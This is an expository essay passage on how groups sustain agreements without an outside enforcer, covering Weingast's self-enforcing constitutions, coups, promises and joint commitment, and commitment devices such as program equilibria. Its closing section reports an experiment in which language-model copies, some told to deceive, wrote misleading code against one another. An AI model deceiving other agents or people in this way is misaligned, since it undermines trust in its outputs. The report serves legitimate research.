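### Does a threat of joint resistance count?

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast, 1997) presents the best-known model of a self-enforcing constitution. In this model, a ruler respects limits on his power only if it is in his interest, and it is in his interest if citizens agree on the limits and would resist together when he crosses them. Weingast therefore treats protecting rights as a coordination problem among citizens.

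Cason and Mui (2012) put numbers on the model in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A ruler can take 6 from either of two citizens, but half is wasted, so he gains only 3. Resisting costs a citizen 1 and works only if both resist. If the ruler robs both, the citizens are in a stag hunt. Each loses 1 if they both resist, a citizen who does nothing loses 6, and one who resists alone loses 7. A citizen does better to resist if she thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the other will, a much easier condition than the stag hunters face.

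A clever ruler therefore robs only one citizen and gives 1 of the 3 he gains to the other. The second citizen now does better by staying quiet, and the victim can't stop the ruler alone. No amount of trust between the citizens solves this problem if they care only about their own payoffs and play only once.

Weingast's solution is to repeat the game. If the favoured citizen stays quiet, the victim will never help her in future, and the ruler will rob them both in every later round. She gains 2 now by staying quiet, because she keeps her share of the loot and avoids the loss from resisting. But she then loses 6 in each later round, which has a present value of 6δ/(1 − δ), where δ is her discount factor. She resists if this future loss is worth at least 2 today, so δ must be at least 0.25.

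This arrangement relies on enforcement in two ways. The ruler holds back because the citizens would respond to a transgression, though they could choose not to. The citizens support each other because any who didn't would lose the others' help. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) later describes law in similar terms, as resting on "decentralized collective punishment" by ordinary people. In both accounts, people rely on a convention to know what to punish and when, so they don't need an outside enforcer, but they still need punishment.

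The threat doesn't always work either. Cason and Mui had students at two universities play the game in groups of three, with neutral labels instead of "ruler" and "citizen". In some sessions, the two citizens could first send each other a private, non-binding message about whether they intended to resist. The table shows how often the ruler robbed somebody in the later rounds.

| | No messages | Messages |
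|---|---|---|
| **New groups every round** | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| **Same group for 50 rounds** | 67.4% | Under 45% |

Repetition helped less than Weingast's model might suggest because the ruler could use it too. In one set of eight-round games, there were nine where the favoured citizen resisted alone in the first round and the ruler kept robbing for most of the game. In eight of those, he switched to robbing that citizen. When the researchers hid the citizens' identities from the ruler to prevent this, joint resistance in the later rounds rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

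Messages helped because they revealed whether the favoured citizen was willing to give up her bribe. When she didn't signal that she would resist, the two citizens resisted together at most 4 per cent of the time. When both signalled that they would, they resisted together in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, although the messages weren't binding. Some of these students were evidently willing to lose money to stop a robbery, a motive that Weingast's model leaves out.

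If one of the five tried to take sole control, he would have the same reason to buy off two of the others instead of threatening all four. Private conversations among those four would be an obstacle for him, so he would have good reason to listen in.

### How quickly a convention can collapse

A regime that survives because everyone expects it to can fall as soon as that expectation changes. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* applies this idea to military coups, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Singh, a political scientist, thinks coups are coordination games, in which each soldier wants to do what the others are doing. He rejects the view that they are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins.

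In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that soldiers choosing a side in a coup want above all to avoid a civil war. The plotters therefore try to persuade them, perhaps by bluffing, that nearly the whole army has already joined and that resistance is futile. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook, because the claim becomes true if enough officers believe it.

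Even loyal officers can be won over in this way. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. An officer may therefore care more about being on the same side as the rest of the army than about which side that is, much as Ann and Bob care more about eating together than about the restaurant. Suppose an officer gets 2 if the whole army stands by the government, 1 if it all joins the coup, and 0 if he ends up fighting his comrades. He will join the coup if he thinks there is more than a two in three chance that the others will. The plotters can therefore recruit him by changing what he expects the others to do, even if he still prefers the government to survive.

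Coup plotters often try to seize radio stations because a broadcast reaches everyone at once, and each listener knows that the others have heard it too. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says that plotters should also shut down any stations they aren't using, and calls the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey a textbook failure. The Turkish president was still able to address the country on television through a video call. In Portugal, by contrast, rebel officers seized radio stations in Lisbon in the early hours of 25 April 1974, and the dictatorship, which had lasted more than forty years, surrendered by that evening.

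The agreement among the five would be exposed to the same danger, as are the elite norms Ngo describes. It could last for years and then end in an afternoon if a rumour convinced three of the five that the other two had already moved.

### When leaving pays

Conventions can also break down when what people want changes. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. Americans had a common interest in preserving the constitution, but some came to think they would do better outside it because of slavery, which led to civil war.

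A group can protect its rules by limiting what anyone could gain from breaking them. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a constitution lasts longer if it lowers the stakes of politics, for powerful elites as well as ordinary citizens. An election then matters too little to either side to be worth a coup. The stakes are hard to lower when people share a decisive source of power, because sole control of it would be worth so much.

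Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, assumes that rival elites with no common power above them face a prisoner's dilemma, which normally ends in strife. They can escape it if a threatened sanction makes defection worth less than cooperation. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for instance, a penalty of 3 for cheating a cooperator would cut the reward for doing so from 5 to 2. The dilemma would then become a stag hunt, in which shared expectations could sustain cooperation. But the penalty has to be in place before shared expectations can do this, and somebody has to be willing to impose it.

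Without that penalty, a convention gives the five no reason to keep their agreement once one of them would rather rule alone. Being sure that the other four will keep their word does not deter that member, and may even make it a good time to break the agreement.

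## Shared commitments: promises, joint undertakings and common values

A member of a group who would rather rule alone may still hold back because she gave the others her word. Philosophers disagree about what such a shared commitment consists of. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied whether people keep their word when they would gain by breaking it and nobody could punish them.

### Four kinds of commitment

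A promise is the most familiar kind of shared commitment. If Ann promises Bob that she will leave the arsenal alone, she owes it to him to do so, and he can release her whenever he likes. Five people who want to bind one another with promises need twenty of them, because each must make one to each of the other four. If Bob makes Ann a promise in return and breaks it, her promise still binds her unless she made it conditional on his keeping his.

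The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who act together have something more unified than a set of promises. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta can demand that he go on, or rebuke him, in a way that a passer-by could not. If he announces that he is going home, she may feel that he should have asked her first. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people create when each openly expresses readiness for it and these expressions are common knowledge among them. Unless they have agreed otherwise, no party can cancel it alone.

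In Gilbert's view, a joint commitment can remain in force even if the people in it don't want to carry it out. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway, and José to complain about his knee, because neither wants to reach the bank, but they are still jointly committed to going there. In the same way, a member of the five who comes to want sole control still owes it to the others not to take it. Gilbert does not mean a moral obligation. People who plan a crime together owe it to one another to do their parts, even though morality forbids them to carry out the plan.

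A joint commitment also takes priority over personal inclination, so José can't justify stopping just by saying he no longer feels like walking. Tossut objects in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment* that if personal preferences don't count at all, nobody could ever defect both rationally and fairly. Gilbert does allow that a party may sometimes be justified, all things considered, in not doing their part.

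Michael Bratman, another philosopher, starts from individuals' intentions. Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a room if each intends that they paint it together, each intends this to come about through both their intentions, their detailed plans fit together, and all this is common knowledge. Each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's does. Obligations often accompany a shared intention, but Bratman doesn't treat them as part of it. So if one of the five changed her mind, their shared intention would end, and whether she had wronged the others would depend on what else they had said or done.

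Gilbert's main evidence against this view is that it seems appropriate to rebuke somebody who fails to do his part. As *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment* explains, she argues that if the others are fully justified in rebuking him, he must have had an obligation to do his part. A follower of Bratman can answer that the obligation came from a promise, or from letting others rely on him.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a fourth idea, team reasoning, in which members ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Suppose two people each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High is obviously the right choice, but it is hard to explain why if each player asks only what she should do, because the answer is to match whatever the other player chooses. If she asks what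 the two of them should do, the answer is clearly that both should choose High.

The same question has a clear answer in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Together, the players get 6 if both keep the agreement, 5 if one breaks it and 2 if both do. Two team reasoners therefore keep it, and neither considers what she could gain alone. But people don't always think of themselves as a team, and a member who stops doing so will see the temptation again. Sugden therefore holds that team reasoning gives a member a reason to act only if she is confident that the others reason in the same way.

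### Could it pay to be someone who keeps agreements?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even a purely self-interested person has reason to keep her word. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever pays best on each occasion. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, even when she could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

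1. People can tell, to some extent, which disposition others have.
2. Constrained maximisers cooperate only with people they take to be like themselves.
3. So they can gain from cooperation that straightforward maximisers usually miss.
4. If people are good enough at telling the two apart, this gain is larger than what constrained maximisers lose by trusting the wrong people and passing up chances to cheat.
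5. It is then rational to become a constrained maximiser.
6. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Gauthier calculated how well people must be able to recognise each other's dispositions for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. In his example, mutual defection is worth 1/3 to each player, mutual cooperation 2/3, successful cheating 1, and being cheated 0. Half the population are constrained maximisers, and people meet at random. When two constrained maximisers meet, *p* is the chance that they recognise each other. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, *q* is the chance that the straightforward maximiser exploits the other. In all other cases both players defect and get 1/3.

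Half the time, a constrained maximiser meets someone like herself, and with probability *p* she gains an extra 1/3. The other half of the time, she meets a straightforward maximiser, and with probability *q* she loses 1/3. Her expected payoff is therefore

1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6.

A straightforward maximiser gains only by cheating a constrained one. He meets one half the time and succeeds with probability *q*, which brings him 1 instead of 1/3. His expected payoff is

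1/3 + *q*/3.

The constrained maximiser does better if *p*/6 − *q*/6 is greater than *q*/3, or equivalently if *p* is more than three times *q*. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and fall for a cheat 20 per cent of the time, they average about 0.43 and the cheats 0.40. If they fall for a cheat 30 per cent of the time instead, they average about 0.42 and the cheats 0.43.

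The required ratio depends on how common constrained maximisers are. If they make up a fraction *r* of the population, *p*/*q* must be greater than 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. This threshold is about 2.1 when nine people in ten are constrained maximisers and 11 when only one in ten is, so a small minority of them would have to be excellent judges of character.

The main objection is that a person would do even better by seeming committed without being so. Someone who passes for a constrained maximiser gets 1 from a partner who trusts him, while a real one gets 2/3. Gauthier replied that people are "translucent", so others can see their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. That may be true of most people, but anyone who gains from deception has a reason to get better at it, and *q* rises as he improves.

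Other philosophers have attacked the sixth step. A disposition that sometimes makes you act against your interests can be useful, but when it does, you would still do better to act differently. The job applicant in Posner and Rasmusen's model gets hired because he would feel guilty if he stole. If he could turn off the guilt once hired, he would gain by doing so, and an employer who knew this wouldn't hire him. Gauthier's argument therefore works best for people whose dispositions are hard to change.

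Some evidence suggests that people can judge each other's dispositions. In an experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), participants talked briefly, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and predicted each other's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) confirmed the result by combining three similar studies of their own with all the known replications. But beating chance is much easier than meeting Gauthier's condition. The participants also had only a few dollars to gain by hiding their intentions, and little time to practise.

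### What happens when people can talk

People are more likely to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they can talk first. Purely self-interested players should ignore such talk, because it doesn't change the payoffs. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of experiments and concluded that the assumption of pure self-interest fails most badly in explaining how language encourages cooperation.

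*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperativeness followed a bell curve, the average person who could talk would be more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a similar analysis of 187 results, found effects of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. Talk is clearly not a weak substitute for penalties, though these figures don't prove that it works better, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

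Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. In the best-known experiment on this question, *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested agreements alone, penalties alone, and both together. Eight participants divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which resembled a fishery in that returns fell as people took more from it. The group did best by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource, whereas self-interested players would put in 64. In some sessions, participants could meet and agree on a plan, but they then decided privately and the researchers enforced nothing. In others, they could pay a fee to fine another participant.

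Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, summarised the results in a review of research on shared resources. The yields in the table are percentages of the most the group could have earned from the resource. The defection rates show how often people broke their agreements.

| What participants could do | Yield | Yield after fees and fines | Defection rate |
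|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% | – |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Talk once, and fine under a system the researchers imposed | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk once, and fine under a system the group adopted | 93% | 90% | 4% |

Groups that could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than groups that could do neither, because they fined each other too much. Groups that talked regularly without fines did slightly better than groups that talked once and had fines imposed by the researchers. Groups that talked and then voted for a system of fines did best, so agreement partly replaced penalties and also made them work better. Ostrom reports that participants who talked before every round also used the time to scold unidentified defectors, so those groups had a mild sanction too.

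Later work casts some doubt on whether penalties add much. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) used a public goods game with nonlinear benefits and costs of contributing, which they considered more realistic. Agreements raised cooperation substantially, but the option to punish did not raise it, with or without an agreement.

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five compatible explanations for why talk helps. Talking may give people a group identity, help them understand the game, let them judge who is cooperative, let them commit to one another, or create and strengthen norms.

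A better understanding of what benefits the group explains little of why its members cooperate. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir simply told participants which plan would earn the group the most. They changed their behaviour in the next round, then went back to overusing the resource.

Judging whether other people will cooperate seems to matter a great deal. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and attributed about 74 per cent of this to people recognising cooperative partners and acting accordingly. This supports Gauthier's first two steps. It also means that much of the benefit of talking comes from finding out who is already willing to cooperate, so that part of the benefit depends on the group having such people.

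Group identity may also play a part. In *The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect*, discussion raised cooperation from 37 to 79 per cent when the benefit went to people's own group, but only from 20 to 30 per cent when they knew from the start that it would go to another group. This is worrying for anyone outside a ruling group, whose members could keep their commitments to one another while caring very little about everyone else.

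Some people in that experiment believed during their discussion that their own group would benefit, and learned only afterwards that the other group would. Of these, 59 per cent still cooperated, compared with 30 per cent when there had been no discussion. Group identity alone doesn't easily explain why they cooperated for the benefit of strangers. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that discussion increases cooperation by bringing social norms to mind, and a norm of keeping promises could explain this result.

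### Why people keep their promises

Someone may keep a promise because she cares about her word, or because she doesn't want to disappoint a person who is counting on her. If one of the five only wants to avoid disappointing the others, she is free to defect once they stop expecting her to be loyal.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied the fear of disappointing others, which they call guilt aversion. In their game, player A can stay out, in which case both players get $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 unless it comes up 1. A is never told what B chose, so an A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a 1.

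Suppose B feels guilty in proportion to how much he thinks A expected to get. If he thinks A was 80 per cent sure that he would roll, he thinks she expected $8 on average and would be let down by that amount if he took the $14. If each dollar of her disappointment bothers him as much as losing 60 cents, his guilt is as bad as losing $4.80. Taking the $14 is then worth only $9.20 to him, so he prefers to roll and keep $10. If he thinks A was only 50 per cent sure, his guilt is as bad as losing $3, so taking the $14 is worth $11 to him and he takes it. A promise can therefore make B more trustworthy by raising what he thinks A expects.

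When B could send A a message first, B became more trustworthy, and people who believed that more was expected of them behaved better. But as Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged, this doesn't show that those beliefs caused the better behavior. People who already intended to roll may have assumed that others could guess they would.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two motives by switching partners. In Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs before a computer chose one student in each pair to decide between the same two options, now in euros. Vanberg then gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what their new partner had been told, but the partner did not know about the switch. A decider could therefore face someone who expected cooperation because of another student's promise.

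Students who had promised to roll, the cooperative choice, did so 73 per cent of the time when they kept their original partner, but only 54 per cent of the time when they were given a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. What they thought their partners expected did not differ significantly between the two cases, so if they had only wanted to meet expectations, they should have treated both kinds of partner alike. Students who had made no promise and kept their partner rolled 52 per cent of the time. A promise therefore seems to have given people a separate reason to cooperate, even though they would never play with the same partner again.

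Other experiments support the same conclusion. In a version of the game where some messages never arrived, 39 per cent of the people who had written an undelivered promise were trustworthy, compared with 11 per cent of those who had written something else. An undelivered promise can't raise the other player's expectations, although people who write promises may be more honest to begin with. In three further experiments, researchers told participants what the other player actually expected of them, and these expectations had almost no relation to how generous the participants were.

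The evidence is mixed. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), people could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and the promise had little more effect than sending nothing. If people cared simply about not breaking their word, the ready-made promise should have bound them too. Perhaps people feel bound mainly by promises they put in their own words or make as part of a real exchange. That would be a reason to doubt the value of a standard declaration that everybody signs.

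Even in Vanberg's experiment, participants broke 27 per cent of their promises to an original partner to gain 4 euros. If five people each independently kept their word 73 per cent of the time, all five would do so only about 21 per cent of the time.

### Is a rebuke a penalty?

Gilbert's account raises a problem for anyone who wants to do without enforcement. Parties to a joint commitment have the standing to rebuke one another, and a rebuke, like a cold shoulder, is a form of enforcement. Gilbert mentions the wish to avoid rebukes as one reason people do their part.

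She also mentions other reasons, such as not wanting to let the others down or simply accepting that the group has settled what one ought to do. A person can also have the standing to rebuke someone without being ready to do it. Marta could be too shy ever to complain, and José would still owe her the rest of the walk. If he keeps going because he owes it to her, he does so without anyone enforcing it.

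A rebuke also gets much of its force from the commitment. If a stranger shouts at José for stopping, he will probably think the stranger is crazy. Marta's complaint stings because he accepts that she is entitled to make it. So while rebukes may help sustain a commitment, they can't easily explain why people feel committed in the first place.

Experiments in which nobody can be rebuked directly test whether people keep promises out of fear of criticism. Vanberg never told recipients what the decider had chosen, and no two students met twice. Other researchers repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment with a procedure that prevented even the experimenters from linking a choice to a person, and got results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Fear of criticism can't explain why people kept their promises in these experiments, though it may well be part of the reason in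 ordinary life.

This is the part of the motive that matters for the five, because a member who has taken sole control of the arsenal has little to fear from the other four's disapproval unless she already cares about what she owes them.

### Choosing members who share the group's values

A group can also try to admit only people who won't want to defect. This differs from enforcement because the group turns candidates away before they can break the agreement.

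Members who care enough about one another have less reason to cheat. Suppose Ann values each point that Bob gets as a fraction *a* of a point for herself. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, keeping the agreement with a loyal partner is worth 3 + 3*a* to her and breaking it is worth 5, so she prefers to keep it if *a* is above two thirds. If the payoff for cheating were 6 instead of 5, she would have to care about Bob as much as herself just to be indifferent.

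Caring about the same cause is less reassuring. Five people may want peace and still disagree about how to achieve it. If one of them becomes convinced that the other four are about to ruin the chance of peace, her desire for it gives her a reason to seize control. Shared values protect the agreement only if they include respect for the agreement or for the others' right to a say.

Selection also has to be very accurate. Suppose half of all candidates are sincere, and a group admits 80 per cent of the sincere ones and 20 per cent of the insincere ones. Four fifths of its members will then be sincere, but in a group of five, all the members will be sincere only about a third of the time. If the group admitted only 5 per cent of the insincere candidates, that chance would rise to about 74 per cent.

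Religious communities offer some evidence on how groups select committed members. Members of a commune share work and property, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States and counted the sacrifices each required, such as giving up alcohol, tobacco or personal possessions. Religious communes required more than twice as many as secular ones and generally lasted longer. Among religious communes, those that required more sacrifices survived longer, but the number of sacrifices made no difference to the survival of secular ones.

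Sosis and Bressler were testing the theory that sacrifices work as costly signals. Suppose life in a commune is worth 8 to a believer and 3 to an idler who only wants free meals. If joining requires a sacrifice of 5, the believer will join and the idler won't. The sacrifice keeps out people who would probably have needed penalties later, but it is not itself a penalty, since nobody imposes it in response to a breach.

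The data do not prove that this is what happened, because a commune that lasted for decades had more time to accumulate rules, and one with strong believers could ask more of them. The results for secular communes suggest that sacrifice does little unless people also believe in what they are sacrificing for. Many of the requirements also applied every day, and members who ignored them risked criticism or expulsion, so a demanding way of life can influence who joins while also relying on ordinary enforcement among members.

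Requiring a sacrifice to join would work badly for a group that controls an arsenal. It keeps idlers out of a commune because they value membership less than believers do, but someone who hopes to seize the arsenal may value membership more than anybody. If a share of control is worth 8 to a sincere candidate and the chance of sole control is worth 50 to an ambitious one, any sacrifice large enough to deter the ambitious candidate will also deter the sincere one. The group would need a test that is harder for an insincere person to pass, such as a long record of giving up power voluntarily.

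### When shared commitments hold

Small groups have an advantage here because their members can get to know one another and talk face to face. Balliet found that communication made more difference in larger groups, but he was measuring how much talking improved cooperation. Most laboratory social dilemmas can also tolerate a few defectors, whereas the agreement among the five cannot.

Agreements also need renewing. In the resource experiment, groups that talked only once broke their agreements about twice as often as groups that talked before every round. People who join later have made no promise unless somebody asks them for one. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo similarly asks what could make agreements binding between the parts of a single mind, or between its earlier and later selves, if nothing outside enforces them. Ngo thinks that keeping commitments could become a focal point, because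 anyone who breaks a predecessor's commitments has to wonder why a successor should respect their own, but calls the idea speculative.

The terms also have to seem fair, which can lower the group's total earnings when members are unequal. *Covenants before the swords* describes an experiment in which some people benefited more from cooperation than others. Most groups reached an agreement, but they usually preferred equal terms to the ones that would have earned the most in total, and they earned well below the maximum.

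Finally, a commitment is safer when people have less to gain by breaking it. In the resource experiment, groups that could talk regularly reached 99 per cent of the possible yield if they had few tokens, but only 73 per cent if they had many. Ostrom compares them to farmers who cut trees with handsaws and farmers with chainsaws, who can do much more damage and are more tempted to cheat. Gauthier's condition also becomes harder to meet as the gain from cheating grows. If successful cheating were worth 10 instead of 1, constrained maximisers would have to recognise each other more than thirty times as often as they fell for a cheat. Even if they always recognised each other, they would have to be fooled by fewer than one cheat in thirty.

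## Commitment devices: penalties set in advance and options removed

A group that doubts its members will keep an agreement can arrange in advance that they gain nothing by breaking it, or that they cannot break it. Schelling's best-known example is an army that crosses a river and burns the bridge behind it. Suppose the enemy plans to attack because it knows the army would rather retreat than fight. Once the bridge is gone, the army has to fight, so an enemy that only wanted an easy victory stays away. The army gains by having fewer options, as long as the enemy can see that the bridge is down.

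Rulers once exchanged relatives as hostages to guarantee treaties. In a 1983 article, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that companies do something similar when they give a trading partner an asset that they forfeit if they break a contract. A good hostage is valuable to its owner but worth little to the holder, who might otherwise falsely claim a breach to keep it. Unlike a burned bridge, which makes a threat believable, a hostage makes a promise believable, which is what members of a group usually need from one another.

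### Kinds of device

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change a person's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the same distinction, between penalising non-compliance and restricting actions. Soft devices include ordinary enforcement, where somebody has to decide to impose the penalty, and automatic-penalty devices, which nobody can call off.

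| Device | Kind | Who sets it up | Why it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deposit that software destroys after a breach | Automatic penalty | One member or all | Defecting costs the deposit |
| A factory built to serve a single customer | Automatic penalty | The supplier | The factory loses its value if the two fall out |
| A burned bridge | Option removed | The army alone | Retreat is impossible |
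| A lock that needs two keys | Option removed | Both keyholders | Neither can open it alone |

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains at most 2 by cheating. If cheating means forfeiting a deposit worth more than 2, keeping the agreement is the better choice whatever the other player does. But if only Ann has paid a deposit, Bob can cheat her without penalty, so each will want to pay only if the other does.

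Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment unilateral if one party can make it alone and multilateral if several have to consent. Either kind can be conditional, and several unilateral conditional commitments can together form a multilateral one. Their example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states commit to giving their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. Each state passes its own law, and the laws take effect only when enough states have joined, so no state has to go first.

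### Why the commitment has to be conditional

Suppose Ann can bind herself before she and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma, but only to a fixed action. If she binds herself to keep the agreement, Bob gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it, so he breaks it and she gets nothing. If she binds herself to break it, he breaks it too and they get 1 each, the same as if she could not bind herself at all.

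Now suppose she can bind herself to keep the agreement if Bob keeps it and to break it if he doesn't. Bob then gets 3 by keeping the agreement and only 1, instead of 5, by breaking it, so he keeps it. Only one of them needs a commitment device.

A stag hunt is easier because an unconditional commitment is enough. If Ann irrevocably sets off after the stag, Bob gets 4 by joining her and 3 by hunting hare, so he joins her. He never wanted to cheat and was only unsure whether she would hunt the stag.

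Ann's conditional commitment requires some way of finding out what Bob will do before it takes effect. This is difficult if they choose at the same time, and harder still if Bob makes the same commitment. If both commit to "I will if you will", their commitments are consistent with both keeping the agreement, but also with both breaking it.

### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published a precise solution in 2004. In his version of the game, people don't choose actions. They write computer programs that choose for them, as follows:

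1. Ann and Bob each hand in a program, which they can't change afterwards.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program.
3. Each program compares that text with its own. If the two are identical it keeps the agreement, and if they differ in any way it breaks it.
4. Ann and Bob receive the payoffs that result from the programs' choices.

If both hand in this program, the texts match and they get 3 each. If Bob hands in anything else, Ann's program finds a difference and breaks the agreement, so he gets 1 at most. Ann is in the same position, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Ann and Bob can cooperate this way even if they play only once and so can't threaten to stop cooperating in later rounds.

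The circularity disappears because comparing two texts doesn't require predicting anything. A program needs access to its own text, but programmers can write programs that reproduce their own source code, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out. The matching program is older than Tennenholtz's paper. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues find it in works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

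Its weakness is that it requires an exact copy. As Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adding a comment that doesn't change what the program does is enough to make the other program defect. Ann and Bob would have to agree on the exact wording first. Five people around a table could do that, but strangers who each wrote their own well-meaning program would almost certainly defect against each other.

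### Matching behaviour instead of text

Programs can avoid this problem by checking what the other program does instead of how it is written. One method uses mathematical proof, an approach that Bárász, Christiano and colleagues developed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and Critch later adapted to programs with limited resources. In the standard example, a program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

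It isn't obvious what two such programs will do when they meet, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. Löb showed that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

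If a short enough proof of the statement "both programs cooperate" existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Anyone can prove this implication by reading the two programs. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof of the statement exists, and a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the programs will find one and cooperate if the limit is high enough.

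Such a program is safe from exploitation because it cooperates only after proving that the other will too. A more trusting design cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the open question of what happens when the two meet. The cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the programs must do opposite things, and the cautious one must be the defector because it can't be exploited.

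The other method is for a program to simulate its opponent, running a copy of it to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a program that avoids this by cooperating a small fraction of the time without running a simulation. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that fraction is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs runs through 20 of them on average. The last one cooperates, and each one above it copies that choice. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, far below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

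Simulation gets harder with more players. In a group of five, each program has four others to simulate. If each still cooperates blindly 5 per cent of the time, every simulation starts 3.8 more on average, and the number grows exponentially. To prevent this, each program would have to cooperate blindly at least three quarters of the time, which would give the others a reason to cheat. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers.

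### What conditional commitments could achieve

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) showed in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that, in any two-person game, conditional commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure for themselves. In their model, each player is free to play the original game without committing to anything.

This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but it doesn't require patience or even a second round. It has the same drawback, because commitments can support mutual defection or terms that heavily favour Ann over Bob, as well as fair cooperation. People still have to find a good agreement and settle who gets what.

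### Tests with language models

For a long time researchers could study these games only with programs that people had written by hand, but language models can now read and write the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they had also scrambled all the other names.

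They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy wrote a new program ten times, each time after seeing its opponent's previous one, and the programs could also read their current opponent's code while running. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

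The deceivers wrote misleading code but did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the type that simply maximised its score always won.

This is weaker evidence for commitment devices than it might appear. The programs relied on reading each other's code mostly in the first round, then responded to the opponent's previous moves. Each match also lasted ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, so ordinary reciprocity could sustain cooperation without code-reading.

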